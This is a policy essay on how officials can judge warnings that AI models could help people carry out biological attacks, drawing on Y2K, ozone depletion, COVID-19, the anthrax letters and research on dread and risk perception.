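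In 2025, leading AI companies also adopted biological safeguards against a danger they could not rule out. When Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, it said it had not established that the model was definitely dangerous enough to need them. The Active Site trial later found no significant benefit to novices from models of that period, and a sceptic could reasonably ask whether the companies had raised another false alarm.

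The trial was too small to settle that question, but it weakens the case for the safeguards a little. If a much larger trial had ruled out any meaningful help from those models, the companies would have had a good reason to relax their safeguards on them.

### Predictions and precautions

A well-made warning is not wrong just because the danger never arrives, Mackie argues, any more than fire insurance was a mistake because the house did not burn down. The comparison works for precautions but not for predictions, and officials need to know which one they are hearing:

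| Statement | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Prediction: "Someone will use AI in a biological attack by the end of 2028" | 2029 begins without such an attack |
| Probability: "There is a 10% chance of such an attack by the end of 2028" | In many similar forecasts, events happen much more or less often than 10% of the time |
| Precaution: "We cannot rule out that this model helps novices, so we are adding safeguards" | Evidence that the model gives little help, or that the safeguards cost more than the risk justifies |

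In June 2026, officials in Wellington, New Zealand, ordered people out of their homes because of a forecast of powerful waves. Hundreds left, but the damage was limited, and critics asked whether the warning had been an overreaction. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick, in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, point out that one buoy recorded a wave of about 10 metres. Forecasters had been right about the waves. The flooding had been much harder to predict because it depended on tides, the shape of the coast and small changes in the storm. The evacuation was a precaution against flooding that might have happened, and an outcome people could see afterwards was not enough to judge it. (Sometimes the harm fails to occur because people acted, which makes a precaution harder still to judge.)

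The insurance argument can also become an excuse. An adviser can say "we cannot rule it out" about almost anything, and no quiet year can prove it false. A long record of quiet years should still count as evidence against the adviser's warnings. If an adviser gives ten independent warnings, each of an event with a 10% chance, the chance that none of the events will happen is 35%. For 50 such warnings, the chance is only 0.5%, so if none of the events happens, an official should suspect that the adviser's probabilities are too high.

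AI companies face this problem because they repeat a similar warning for each new model. Every one of these warnings may be justified, yet officials may stop listening if nothing ever seems to follow. Companies can reduce the risk by attaching conditions to a precaution when they announce it:

We are adding these safeguards because our tests cannot show whether the model would help an untrained person. We are not predicting an attack. We will review the safeguards when the next laboratory trial is published, and relax them if the results rule out a doubling of novices' success rate.

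The last sentence gives critics a way to show that the precaution is no longer needed, and it gives the company a reason to speak up afterwards. Mackie reports that when people understand why a false alarm happened, their response to the next warning usually doesn't fall. Eaves and colleagues want public reviews after emergencies for the same reason. The cause of the false alarm also matters. In Carnation, Washington, a crew working on a warning siren set it off by accident. It was the first of eight false alarms in four years, which Nautilus reports left residents with lasting stress. After that many false alarms, explaining that another one was an accident is unlikely to restore much confidence.

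### Warnings that may never be resolved

A minister who hears that AI could help with a biological attack may leave office without learning whether the warning was right. Suppose the warning is right and AI has raised the annual chance of an attack from 1% to 3%. The chance of five years passing without an attack would still be 86%, compared with 95% if the annual risk had stayed at 1%. Someone who was initially 50% confident in the warning should still be about 47% confident after five years without an attack.

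Officials are unlikely to reason this way. They may take the quiet years as proof of a false alarm, as critics did within months with GPT-2. The size of the cry-wolf effect in weather studies is a poor guide to AI uplift, because the people in those studies were responding to a record of hits and misses that does not exist for biological attacks. The benefit of adding probabilities may also not carry over, since nobody has a defensible probability for an attack.

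The tornado surveys may still be relevant. If people misjudge the accuracy of warnings they can check several times a year, officials' beliefs about AI warnings will probably depend even less on the actual record, and may depend more on whether officials trust the source. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, people who trusted their local weather providers thought false alarms were less common, although that belief could also be a reason for their trust.

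Advisers can also build a track record on uplift by making predictions that can be checked. Forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would complete the core tasks in the Active Site trial. An official who remembers this has good reason to discount the same forecasters' next estimate of novices' success, but much less reason to doubt a report that test scores are rising. An adviser could write down a prediction for the next wet-lab trial before its results come out, and tell the minister afterwards how close it was.

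## How can a warning be judged if it prevents the harm?

A warning about an attack is meant to make people act, and if they act well, the attack may never happen. If there is no attack, nobody can tell from that alone whether the warning was sound or needless. An adviser's prediction about a laboratory trial, by contrast, is easy to check because nothing a minister does will change the result.

### Three ideas with similar names

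People often call this problem the prevention paradox, but the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used that name for something else. His *Strategy of prevention* (1981) drew on research into heart disease, and in 1985 he defined the paradox as a measure that greatly benefits a population but offers little to each participant. In a British study he cited, about 4% of the men had a heart attack within five years. If 1,000 such men changed their diet and this prevented 30% of their heart attacks, there would be 28 heart attacks instead of 40, but 988 of the men would have had the same outcome without the change.

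*Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, from Cambridge Public Health, describes how a policy can be brilliant for the population but of marginal use to any individual. When each person gains so little, even a small risk of side effects can cancel the benefit. Geoffrey Rose's example was a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved in a large trial, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 a year. Biological safeguards on AI models raise a similar problem. Most people whose questions a model refuses are probably students and scientists who mean no harm, and they are inconvenienced without noticing any benefit.

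Rose's paradox would remain even if everyone knew exactly how many heart attacks the diet had prevented, whereas the preparedness paradox arises because people don't know how much harm a precaution prevented. When precautions succeed, the harm doesn't happen, so the warning looks exaggerated afterwards. In 2022, for example, the American commentator Matt Walsh suggested that the ozone hole and acid rain had never been much of a threat, since people no longer talked about them.

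The third idea, from sociology, is the self-defeating prediction, which changes people's behaviour so that it does not come true. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) mainly discusses the opposite, such as a false rumour that a bank is failing, which ruins the bank by making depositors withdraw their money. It mentions the self-defeating kind in a footnote, as the "suicidal prophecy". Merton had described the idea in 1936, using Marx's prediction that workers would become poorer. That prediction encouraged workers to organise, which helped keep it from coming true.

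If an adviser says there will be an attack by 2028, and the warning prompts precautions that stop it, the prediction turns out false. The adviser can avoid such a self-defeating prediction by saying that an attack is likely unless governments act, but people may still conclude afterwards that there was never any danger.

### The Year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved computer memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s many experts feared widespread failures at midnight on 31 December 1999. Very little went wrong after the world had spent about $300 billion (The Conversation, *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*), or as much as $500 billion (Quiggin 2005, *The Y2K scare*), on preparations.

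Quiggin, an economist who had called the Y2K problem overstated in 1999, argues that most of the money spent on it was wasted. His best evidence comes from places that prepared less. Italy's official Y2K committee first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy for five weeks around New Year. But Italy came through about as smoothly as countries that had prepared for years. Small businesses that had done nothing also reopened with few problems.

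The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) defends the spending but acknowledges that countries that largely ignored the problem had little more difficulty than those that did a lot about it. One explanation it offers is that many of the countries that ignored it depended less on computers. Quiggin accepts that this might be true of very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. Old software was supposed to be the main source of the problem, so countries with older computers should have had more failures.

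A better explanation is that the countries that prepared also protected the others. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, a press report from the time reposted by the Cult Education Institute, states that Motorola, an American electronics company, spent $225 million on the Y2K bug, some of it on support for paging and radio networks in Italy. The report adds that some countries may have done more work in the final months than outsiders realised. Quiggin replies that expertise from other countries could not have helped much if somebody had to check vast numbers of devices one by one, as the warnings claimed.

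The comparison with Italy suggests that the most thorough countries gained little from their extra work, given what everyone else was doing, but it cannot show what would have happened if nobody had fixed anything.

Quiggin's other test uses a forecast by the consultancy Gartner, which expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, as computers began to process dates in 2000. (*Y2K*, an essay on Quiggin's website, gives the figure as around 30%.) That implied about two failures in 2000 for every one in 1999. Since there were no reports of critical systems failing in 1999, Quiggin argues, the best forecast for 2000 was also zero. That reasoning works for organisations that had not prepared, but a quiet 1999 at the others could have meant that their repairs were working.

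The bug did cause failures. In surveys before the date change, over 70% of American companies said they had already had Year 2000 faults, and the public noticed almost none of them. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* mentions satellites that were out of action for hours. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome test results. Staff did not find the error until May 2000, so a count of failures on New Year's Day would have missed it.

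Repairs to important systems therefore almost certainly prevented some harm, but nobody has shown that they prevented a catastrophe. The experience of Italy and the small businesses is good evidence that much of the other work could have waited until something broke.

### Ozone depletion

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone protects people from ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol. Every country has since joined the treaty, and CFCs spread around the whole planet, so no country can be used as a comparison to show what would have happened without the limits.

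Researchers have to use models to estimate what would have happened if a warning had been ignored. In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a world in which production of ozone-depleting gases had kept growing by 3% a year. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone compared with 1980, and by 2065 it had lost two-thirds.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, but scientists can check the steps by which CFCs were predicted to destroy ozone. When researchers flew through the ozone hole in 1987, they found that ozone fell sharply where a reactive form of chlorine rose. Chlorine in the upper atmosphere peaked in the 1990s and then declined, as expected if the treaty was working. Measurements can also show when prevention is failing. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising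 again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

The evidence that the treaty prevented severe ozone loss is very strong. Estimates of the skin cancers it prevented are less certain, because they depend on how people would have behaved under stronger sunlight. The 3% growth rate is also an assumption. Some American consumers were already giving up CFC spray cans in the 1970s, so use might have grown more slowly even without a treaty.

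### COVID-19 measures in early 2020

In March 2020 modellers at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments did nothing and people did not change their behaviour, a situation they described as unlikely. Far fewer people died that spring, but this could not refute the estimate, because people did change their behaviour. Critics still cited the gap as proof that the modellers had exaggerated.

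Another Imperial study estimated that government measures had saved about 3.1 million lives in 11 European countries by early May 2020. The researchers compared actual deaths with a simulation in which people, implausibly, kept meeting as usual while hospitals filled up. Other scientists showed that different reasonable models produced very different estimates of the measures' effect.

The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson tried to separate the effect of government orders from that of people's own choices. They used phone location data to compare visits to American businesses in neighbouring places with different rules. Visits fell by 60%, but legal restrictions explained only seven percentage points of the fall. Most people who stayed away seem to have done so by choice, perhaps because of the warnings, news of deaths, or both. If the warnings persuaded people to stay away, they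 may have saved lives even where the orders added little.

Sweden, which kept many businesses and schools open, is the best-known comparison. By the end of June 2020 its death rate from COVID-19 was about five times Denmark's and ten times Norway's, but lower than Britain's. By several estimates of excess deaths up to the end of 2022, Sweden did about as well as its neighbours. The result depends on the countries and dates compared. Swedes also cut their contacts voluntarily, so Sweden's death rate does not show what would have happened without any change in behaviour.

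Reduced contact almost certainly prevented many deaths in early 2020, because the COVID-19 virus spreads through contact. Researchers still disagree about how many of those deaths government orders prevented.

### Who gets the credit?

Prevention makes a poor story. *The paradox of prevention* illustrates this with an imaginary television series that invites viewers to tune in next week to see whether Betty's blood pressure is still down. Politicians also struggle to get credit for prevention. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US government disaster spending with presidential election results and found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster, but not for spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in future damage.

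Voters' gratitude for relief can also last. After floods along the river Elbe in 2002, the German government quickly provided aid. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller estimated that this raised the governing party's vote share in flooded areas by about seven percentage points, and that a quarter of the gain remained at the next election three years later.

Rose's paradox may explain part of this pattern. Relief goes to people who have just lost something, while preparedness helps each voter slightly at some unknown date. Voters also cannot easily tell useful preparation from waste, so their lack of enthusiasm is not necessarily foolish.

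The Year 2000 problem produced the opposite incentive. Quiggin points out that people who argued for waiting until systems broke had little to gain from being right and would be blamed for any serious failure. Those who argued for repairing everything risked almost nothing, because they could credit the repairs if little went wrong. The threat of lawsuits strengthened the incentive to repair everything.

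The difference may be that the date change had a deadline, and everyone knew whom to blame if a system failed. Biological attacks have no deadline, so elected officials may prepare too little, as they do for floods. An AI company has more reason to fear blame if someone uses its model in an attack, but it also risks losing customers to competitors if it adds strict safeguards.

### An excuse for any failed warning

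Critics of the preparedness paradox worry that it lets anyone defend a bad warning by pointing out that the harm never came. By the same reasoning, a man who throws scraps of paper from a train to keep elephants away could claim success because there are no elephants around. The critics are right that the absence of harm doesn't by itself show whether a warning was justified.

The problem gets worse as people claim more for their precautions. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a threat is real, and that a real threat would bring a 40% chance of an attack over the next few years if nobody took precautions. If those years pass without an attack, the official's estimate should change as follows:

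| Share of attacks that the precautions would stop | Chance that the threat was real, after no attack |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5% |
| Three-quarters | 47% |
| All | 50% |

If someone claims that the precautions work perfectly, waiting to see whether the harm occurs cannot refute the warning. The claim has to be tested another way, and the three historical cases suggest what to look for.

A comparison group is most useful when its members took fewer precautions and did not benefit from anyone else's. Italy benefited from preparations elsewhere, so comparing other countries with it probably makes those preparations look less useful than they were. Sweden only partly meets the condition of having taken fewer precautions.

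Predictions are more convincing when the forecaster recorded beforehand what to expect if people act and if they don't. Without such a record, a warner can decide afterwards that the actual outcome is what successful precautions would have produced. Imperial's modellers stated their conditions in advance.

Intermediate outcomes are steps between the precaution and the harm, such as the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere. Engineers working on the Year 2000 problem could observe an even better intermediate outcome by copying an unrepaired system, setting its clock forward and seeing what failed. Governments could have collected these results to estimate how much damage the repairs had prevented. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion on the problem, but the official account of its programme was a 17-page report that did not compare costs and benefits.

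### If no AI-assisted attack occurs

Suppose that by 2030 nobody has used AI in a biological attack. AI companies might credit their safeguards, but there are at least two other explanations:

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards stopped people who would otherwise have succeeded | People do much better with safeguards off than with them on |
| Nobody seriously tried | Police, intelligence agencies and AI companies find few or no real attempts |
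| People tried but lacked the ability, even with AI | Participants fail in trials with safeguards off, and investigators find failed attempts |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and police might also have stopped a plot that AI had helped. A few years without an attack would not show which are true, because attacks are so rare anyway.

Wet-lab trials with safeguards switched off can test the third explanation by itself. The participants are all trying to complete the tasks and the safety filters are off, so neither lack of intent nor filtering can explain their failures. A model may still refuse some questions because of its training, so researchers should record those refusals. The Active Site trial used this design, and its null result gives some support to the third explanation for novices using mid-2025 models. It also weakens any claim that filters on those models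 prevented many attacks by novices, since a filter can only block help that a model would otherwise have given. But the trial was too small to be conclusive, and it tested only novices.

A large effect in such a trial would show that the model provides uplift without safeguards, but not whether safeguards prevent it. Testing that would require a third group that used the same model with its safeguards on. Suppose 7% of people with only the internet succeeded, compared with 20% of those with the unprotected model and 9% of those with the protected one. The safeguards would then have removed 11 of the 13 percentage points of uplift. For an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between 20% and 9%, the trial would need about 125 people per group, or roughly two and a half times as many people in total as Active Site recruited.

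The third group's results would probably make safeguards look more effective than they are. A real attacker could spend days looking for a way around a filter, or switch to an open-weight model without one. Students in a trial have little reason to search that long, and the researchers would presumably stop them from switching models. Evidence on how well safeguards withstand a determined attacker would have to come from tests in which experts try to break them.

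Companies' refusal records could help show whether anyone is trying to make a biological weapon with AI, but raw counts would mislead. Suppose a model has 10 million users, ten of whom want to make a weapon. A filter that catches nine of those ten, and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, would flag about 10,000 people. Only nine of them would want to make a weapon, so the count would greatly overstate the number of attacks prevented. It would be more useful if experts reviewed a random sample of the flagged conversations and companies reported whether those users gave up, reworded their questions or left. A company can't see what people do on a competitor's model, so it might mistake someone who moved elsewhere for someone it had stopped.

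Incident reports would be rarer but more informative. After a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, police reported that he had used ChatGPT to ask about explosives. Investigators of a failed biological plot might similarly recover the suspect's conversations and learn whether a model refused to help, whether the suspect found the answer elsewhere, and which step went wrong. Even a few such cases would show that somebody had tried and might show what stopped them.

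Developers could say in advance what they expect each of these sources to show. If novices using the newest models still failed with the filters off, and reviewers found that nearly all the refused requests came from students and scientists, a developer would have little reason to think its filters had stopped novices. It would then have to justify the filters by the help they might deny to more skilled attackers, and weigh that benefit against the burden on everyone else.

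## How does dread of bioterrorism affect policy?

People can come to think precautions were unnecessary after a few quiet years, but one small attack can reverse that view. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. Within about two years, the federal government was spending several billion dollars a year on biodefence. Part of the reason may be that bioterrorism is a dread risk, meaning that people see it as catastrophic, uncontrollable, involuntary and fatal, and fear it more than its expected toll implies. Briefing a minister on AI uplift raises the same fear, even when the briefing reports a trial that found no significant effect.

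### How psychologists measured dread

In the 1970s, psychologists began to study why people accept some dangerous activities and reject others that kill fewer people. For *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked 76 people in Oregon connected to the League of Women Voters, a civic group, to judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. The participants used seven-point scales to rate nine features of each, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it kills many people at once and whether people can think about it calmly.

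Many of these ratings rise and fall together, so a statistical method called factor analysis can combine them into a few underlying scales. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) presents the best-known result, a map of 81 hazards on two scales, "dread" and "unknown". Hazards score high on dread if people see them as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. They score high on unknown if people see them as new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to cause harm. People tended to see hazards that scored higher on dread as riskier and to want them regulated more strictly.

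Biological weapons were on neither list. The closest hazards on the 1987 map were nerve gas accidents, which scored very high on dread, and DNA technology, which scored very high on the unknown factor. An attack with a germ designed with AI's help would probably score high on both, though this is an inference from the map.

The map is based on group averages, which hide disagreement between people. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that these factors explain only about a fifth of the differences in how individuals judge risks. Researchers also disagree about whether the dread factor measures an emotion or mainly reflects how bad the consequences would be. If the latter, a high dread score does not show that people are irrational.

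### The evidence for probability neglect

Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, makes a stronger claim, that people with intense emotions focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay too little attention to its likelihood. The legal scholar's main evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people to imagine a study that carried some chance of either a $20 penalty or a short, painful electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The table shows the median answers:

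| Possible outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid a near-certain penalty as to avoid an unlikely one, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid a near-certain shock as to avoid an unlikely one.

The choices were hypothetical, and a related finding failed to replicate. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, records one attempt from 2018 that found a small effect in the opposite direction. That attempt tested attractive outcomes, so it weakens the general theory but does not directly test the result about shocks.

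Sunstein also asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description of the cancer and others a gruesome one. When the risk was ten times as high, the average payment rose by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the gruesome one, but this difference was not statistically significant. In dollars, the two increases were nearly the same ($123 and $108), so the contrast appears only in percentages.

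People are bad at responding to small probabilities even without strong emotions. In another experiment that Sunstein describes, people offered to pay about the same amount for insurance against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. Someone who treats a remote chance of bioterrorism as a serious threat may therefore be frightened, or may not know how to interpret such a small number.

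### Road deaths after September 2001

Fear can also lead people into more dangerous behaviour. Gigerenzer (2006) estimated in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* that about 1,600 Americans died on the roads in the year after the September 11 attacks because they drove to avoid flying. That is six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked flights.

Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes in each month with the average for the previous five years, allowing for a slight rise that had begun before the attacks. He found 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected from October 2001 to September 2002. Driving had also increased, especially on rural interstate highways, where people make many of their long journeys. Traffic there was 5.2% higher in the last three months of 2001 than a year earlier, compared with growth of about 1% before the attacks.

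Su, Tran and colleagues disputed this in *Driving under the influence (of stress)* (2009). They found no significant national increase in driving or road deaths in the last three months of 2001. Road deaths did rise significantly in the Northeast, as did fatal accidents in which police cited a driver for an alcohol or drug offense. They suggested that people who lived near the attacks drove worse because of stress.

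The null result for driving is weak evidence, because the main test used only nine data points and had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. Other researchers compared individual states and found that road deaths had risen more than usual in 39 of 51 (counting Washington, D.C.), and that driving had increased most in states with more highway per person. Economists who adjusted for weather and long-term trends estimated as many as 2,300 additional road deaths.

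The attacks probably caused many extra road deaths, but nobody can say how many were due to dread, because new security checks had also made flying less convenient and nobody recorded which drivers would otherwise have flown. *Terror attacks influence driving behavior in Israel* (Stecklov and Goldstein, 2004) found that fatal accidents rose by 35% three days after an attack, which does not look like people switching from planes to cars.

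The side effects of fear also depend on what alternatives people have. After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, Spaniards took fewer trains for about two months, but they did not drive more, and road deaths did not rise. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) reports that after the 2005 bombings in London, people used the Underground less and some took up cycling instead. An official who restricts AI models out of fear should consider what users would switch to, since an open-weight model with no safeguards could be worse.

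### The response to the anthrax letters

The anthrax letters sent to news organisations and two US senators in September and October 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from roughly half a billion dollars in 2001 to several billion a year by 2003. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion for Project BioShield to buy vaccines and drugs over ten years.

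The anthrax letters were one of several causes. They arrived within weeks of the September 11 attacks, when officials were also worried about Iraq and had learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme had been. That makes it hard to separate dread from a reasonable response to new information.

The government's smallpox campaign is a clearer example of official concern and individual behaviour diverging. Doctors had eradicated smallpox by 1980, but officials feared that Iraq or a terrorist group might have secret stocks of it. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a vaccination plan, but said he knew of no imminent attack.

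| Group | Planned | Vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel | About 500,000 | More than 450,000 by May 2003 |
| Volunteer health workers, first stage | About 500,000 | Fewer than 40,000 civilians in all by the end of 2003 |
| Other health and emergency workers, second stage | Up to 10 million | This stage largely never happened |

Vaccination was compulsory for the military personnel but voluntary for the civilians, and the number of civilians vaccinated was about 8% of the first target. Yet in a late 2002 survey by Robert Blendon's team at Harvard, about six in ten Americans said they would choose to be vaccinated if they could.

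The public and the health workers were different groups, and saying in a poll that you want a vaccine is easier than getting vaccinated. Health workers also knew that the smallpox vaccine has unusually serious side effects. Reports of heart inflammation appeared in the spring of 2003, and Congress did not agree to compensate injured volunteers until April. A later review by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, criticised officials for never fully explaining why the campaign was needed.

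Sunstein expects people to pay more attention to probability when they can see a precaution's downsides. That fits the campaign, because each volunteer faced a known medical risk to guard against a threat that nobody had quantified. Officials who restrict AI models usually experience few of the downsides themselves, so an adviser should explain those downsides to them.

### Did officials exaggerate the threat?

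The arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg argued in a 2005 book that American officials and experts had systematically and deliberately exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism. By Leitenberg's count, the government had spent about $30 billion in a few years with almost no analysis of what terrorists could do.

Leitenberg criticised exercises such as Dark Winter, a June 2001 simulation in which former officials acted out a smallpox attack. In the scenario, each patient at first infected about ten others, a higher rate than many epidemiologists thought realistic. The players saw a frightening epidemic, but its size depended heavily on that rate.

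Alarm about biological weapons can also draw terrorists' attention to them. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that his group noticed biological weapons only after its enemies kept saying how easily people could make them. Public claims that AI lets anyone build a bioweapon could have the same effect, even if false.

Defenders of the spending, including Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's infectious disease research, replied that much of it would also help against natural diseases. They were at least partly right, because a smallpox vaccine developed with biodefence money became the main vaccine against mpox in 2022.

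Nearly any large research budget produces something useful, so to judge biodefence spending by its other benefits, we would have to know what the same money would have achieved if officials had aimed it at natural diseases from the start. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter complaining that biodefence was drawing money away from research on germs that mattered more to public health. Health officials disputed their figures.

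Expanding biodefence also meant that more people worked with dangerous germs. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, spending to prevent another attack may have increased the number of people able to carry one out.

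### Is dread a bias?

Most of the expected harm from bioterrorism comes from attacks that are much rarer and much larger than one that kills five people. Expected deaths, meaning the number of deaths multiplied by their probability, are therefore a better test of whether spending billions of dollars was rational than the five deaths alone.

The next table does this with the Forecasting Research Institute's estimates for a human-caused outbreak in 2028, assuming that the outbreak kills 100,000 people. It values each death avoided at $10 million, a round number close to those that US regulators use:

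| Chance of the outbreak in a year | Expected deaths | Value of halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (lower quarter of forecasters) | 5 | $25 million |
| 0.3% (median) | 300 | $1.5 billion |
| 1% (upper quarter) | 1,000 | $5 billion |

A programme that costs $5 billion a year and halves the risk would break even only at the top of this range. If the outbreak killed a million people, the programme would be worth three times its cost even at the median. The table shows that spending heavily to prevent an unlikely outbreak can be reasonable, provided the programme reduces the risk. It cannot show whether the spending after 2001 was justified, because the forecasts include accidents and cover the whole world.

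An individual can also sensibly ignore a risk that a government should not ignore. In Sunstein's example, few people would change their plans over a one in 500,000 chance of harm, but among 200 million people that chance would mean about 400 cases.

Fear may also reflect values that a count of deaths leaves out. Many people think it is worse to be murdered than to die in an accident, and an epidemic can close schools and make people afraid of their neighbours. Slovic has long argued that experts should respect such concerns. Sunstein accepts that some are legitimate, but thinks probability neglect explains much of the disagreement between experts and the public.

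People's values can explain why they worry a lot about bioterrorism, but cannot easily explain why they worry equally at very different probabilities. Someone who considers a death from terrorism three times as bad as a road death should pay more to prevent it, but should still pay much more to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of it than a 1 in 100,000 chance.

That test works only when someone can estimate the probabilities. Sunstein concedes that focusing on the worst case can be sensible when no one can estimate them, which is roughly the situation with AI-assisted attacks. Even then, an official also has to consider the worst outcome that restricting AI could cause.

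### What polls measure

Pollsters have rarely asked about AI and biological weapons together. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Their concern could be about jobs or children's schoolwork. In Chapman University's survey of American fears, about half of adults have said in recent years that they are afraid of biological warfare, but the question does not mention AI.

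Adding the two results together would not measure fear of AI-assisted attacks. Asking people directly, "How worried are you that terrorists will use AI to make a bioweapon?" would put a frightening picture in the minds of some who may never have thought about it. Pollsters could learn more by giving random halves of the sample different probabilities of an attack and comparing how much each half would give up to prevent it.

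### Vivid scenarios, reassurance and action

A detailed story can seem more probable than a plain statement, although each added detail makes it less probable. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, even though its scenario included the break in relations that the first group was asked about.

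A single word can have a similar effect. Sunstein describes an experiment in which people were willing to pay more for flight insurance against "terrorism" than for insurance against death from any cause, which would include terrorism.

A vivid story can make an attack seem more likely than it is, which an adviser can correct by giving a better estimate. But it can also make people stop caring how likely the attack is, and then a better estimate may not help much. It is therefore safer to leave out the story unless the official needs it to make a decision.

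The Hindustan Times report on AI and bioterrorism opens by asking how easily a malicious person with no expertise could create and spread a pathogen. It gives the null result of the Active Site trial several paragraphs later, so readers who stop early see only the frightening question. According to the same report, one evaluator found that an attack plan written with Anthropic's Mythos model included steps that would guarantee failure. A minister shown such a plan would probably be alarmed by it and unable to see its flaws.

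Reassurance does not reliably reduce fear. Sunstein cites research in which people became more worried after discussing a small risk, even when most of what they heard was credible reassurance. People who hear one alarming and one reassuring account also tend to give the alarming one more weight, whether it comes from government or industry.

False reassurance is worse. In October 2001, officials kept a Washington mail centre open after an anthrax letter had passed through it. They believed a sealed envelope posed little danger to the people handling it, but two of the centre's workers died.

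Experiments by Peter Sandman and colleagues, which compared radon with radiation from nuclear waste, had better results. Even when the risk was the same, people found nuclear waste far more threatening, a difference almost as large as the effect of raising the risk 4,000-fold. Comparing the risk with normal levels reduced the difference, but only to the equivalent of a 2,000-fold increase. Fear fell considerably when a trusted, neutral source combined such comparisons with an action standard, a stated level of risk at which people should act.

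In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 articles and found that frightening messages were also more persuasive when they told people they could do something effective. The researchers measured attitudes, intentions and behaviour, so the finding does not show that people felt less afraid. Most of the messages were about personal health, where the action might be to stop smoking or have a test.

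A minister cannot take a personal precaution against AI uplift, but can decide in advance what evidence would justify a new rule. An adviser could write:

Very few novices completed the laboratory tasks in the 2025 trial, with or without AI. We do not know whether newer models would help them more. A follow-up trial is under way, and we recommend deciding now what result would lead you to require stronger safeguards.

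The last sentence gives the minister something to do besides worry or wait. It also sets a standard for action before anyone knows the result, when a frightening headline is less likely to influence that standard.

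## Why do some risk findings cause alarm and others go unnoticed?

Dread helps explain why people fear bioterrorism, but not why one finding about AI and biology alarms them while another gets little attention. That depends partly on how the finding is passed on after publication. Few ministers read trial reports. They usually get a version that has passed through a press office, a journalist and an adviser, each of whom can strengthen or weaken the message.

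*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed the framework of the same name to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes have enormous consequences. The framework also covers the weakening of a risk signal, which the paper calls attenuation.

### From an event to its side effects

The process starts with an event, such as an accident or a new study. Most people don't experience it directly and learn about it through signals, such as news stories and conversations. Kasperson and colleagues call those who pass signals on "stations", including scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends. Each station ignores some signals, interprets the rest and sends out a new message.

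Scientists can change a message before anyone else hears it. In 1984, when the public was worried about contaminated food and water, the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed a pesticide called EDB. The agency concentrated on exposure through food and water, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source. Journalists and politicians therefore heard about tainted food from the start, but not about polluted air.

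Four features of information can strengthen a signal about a risk: how much of it there is, whether people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it brings to mind (a mushroom cloud, for instance). People then respond according to their values, their mental shortcuts and the groups they belong to. They may also avoid a place or product that has acquired a bad image.

People's response to an event also depends on what it seems to reveal about the future, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people understand trains, while a small accident in a genetic engineering laboratory may cause a lot if it suggests that nobody has the risk under control.

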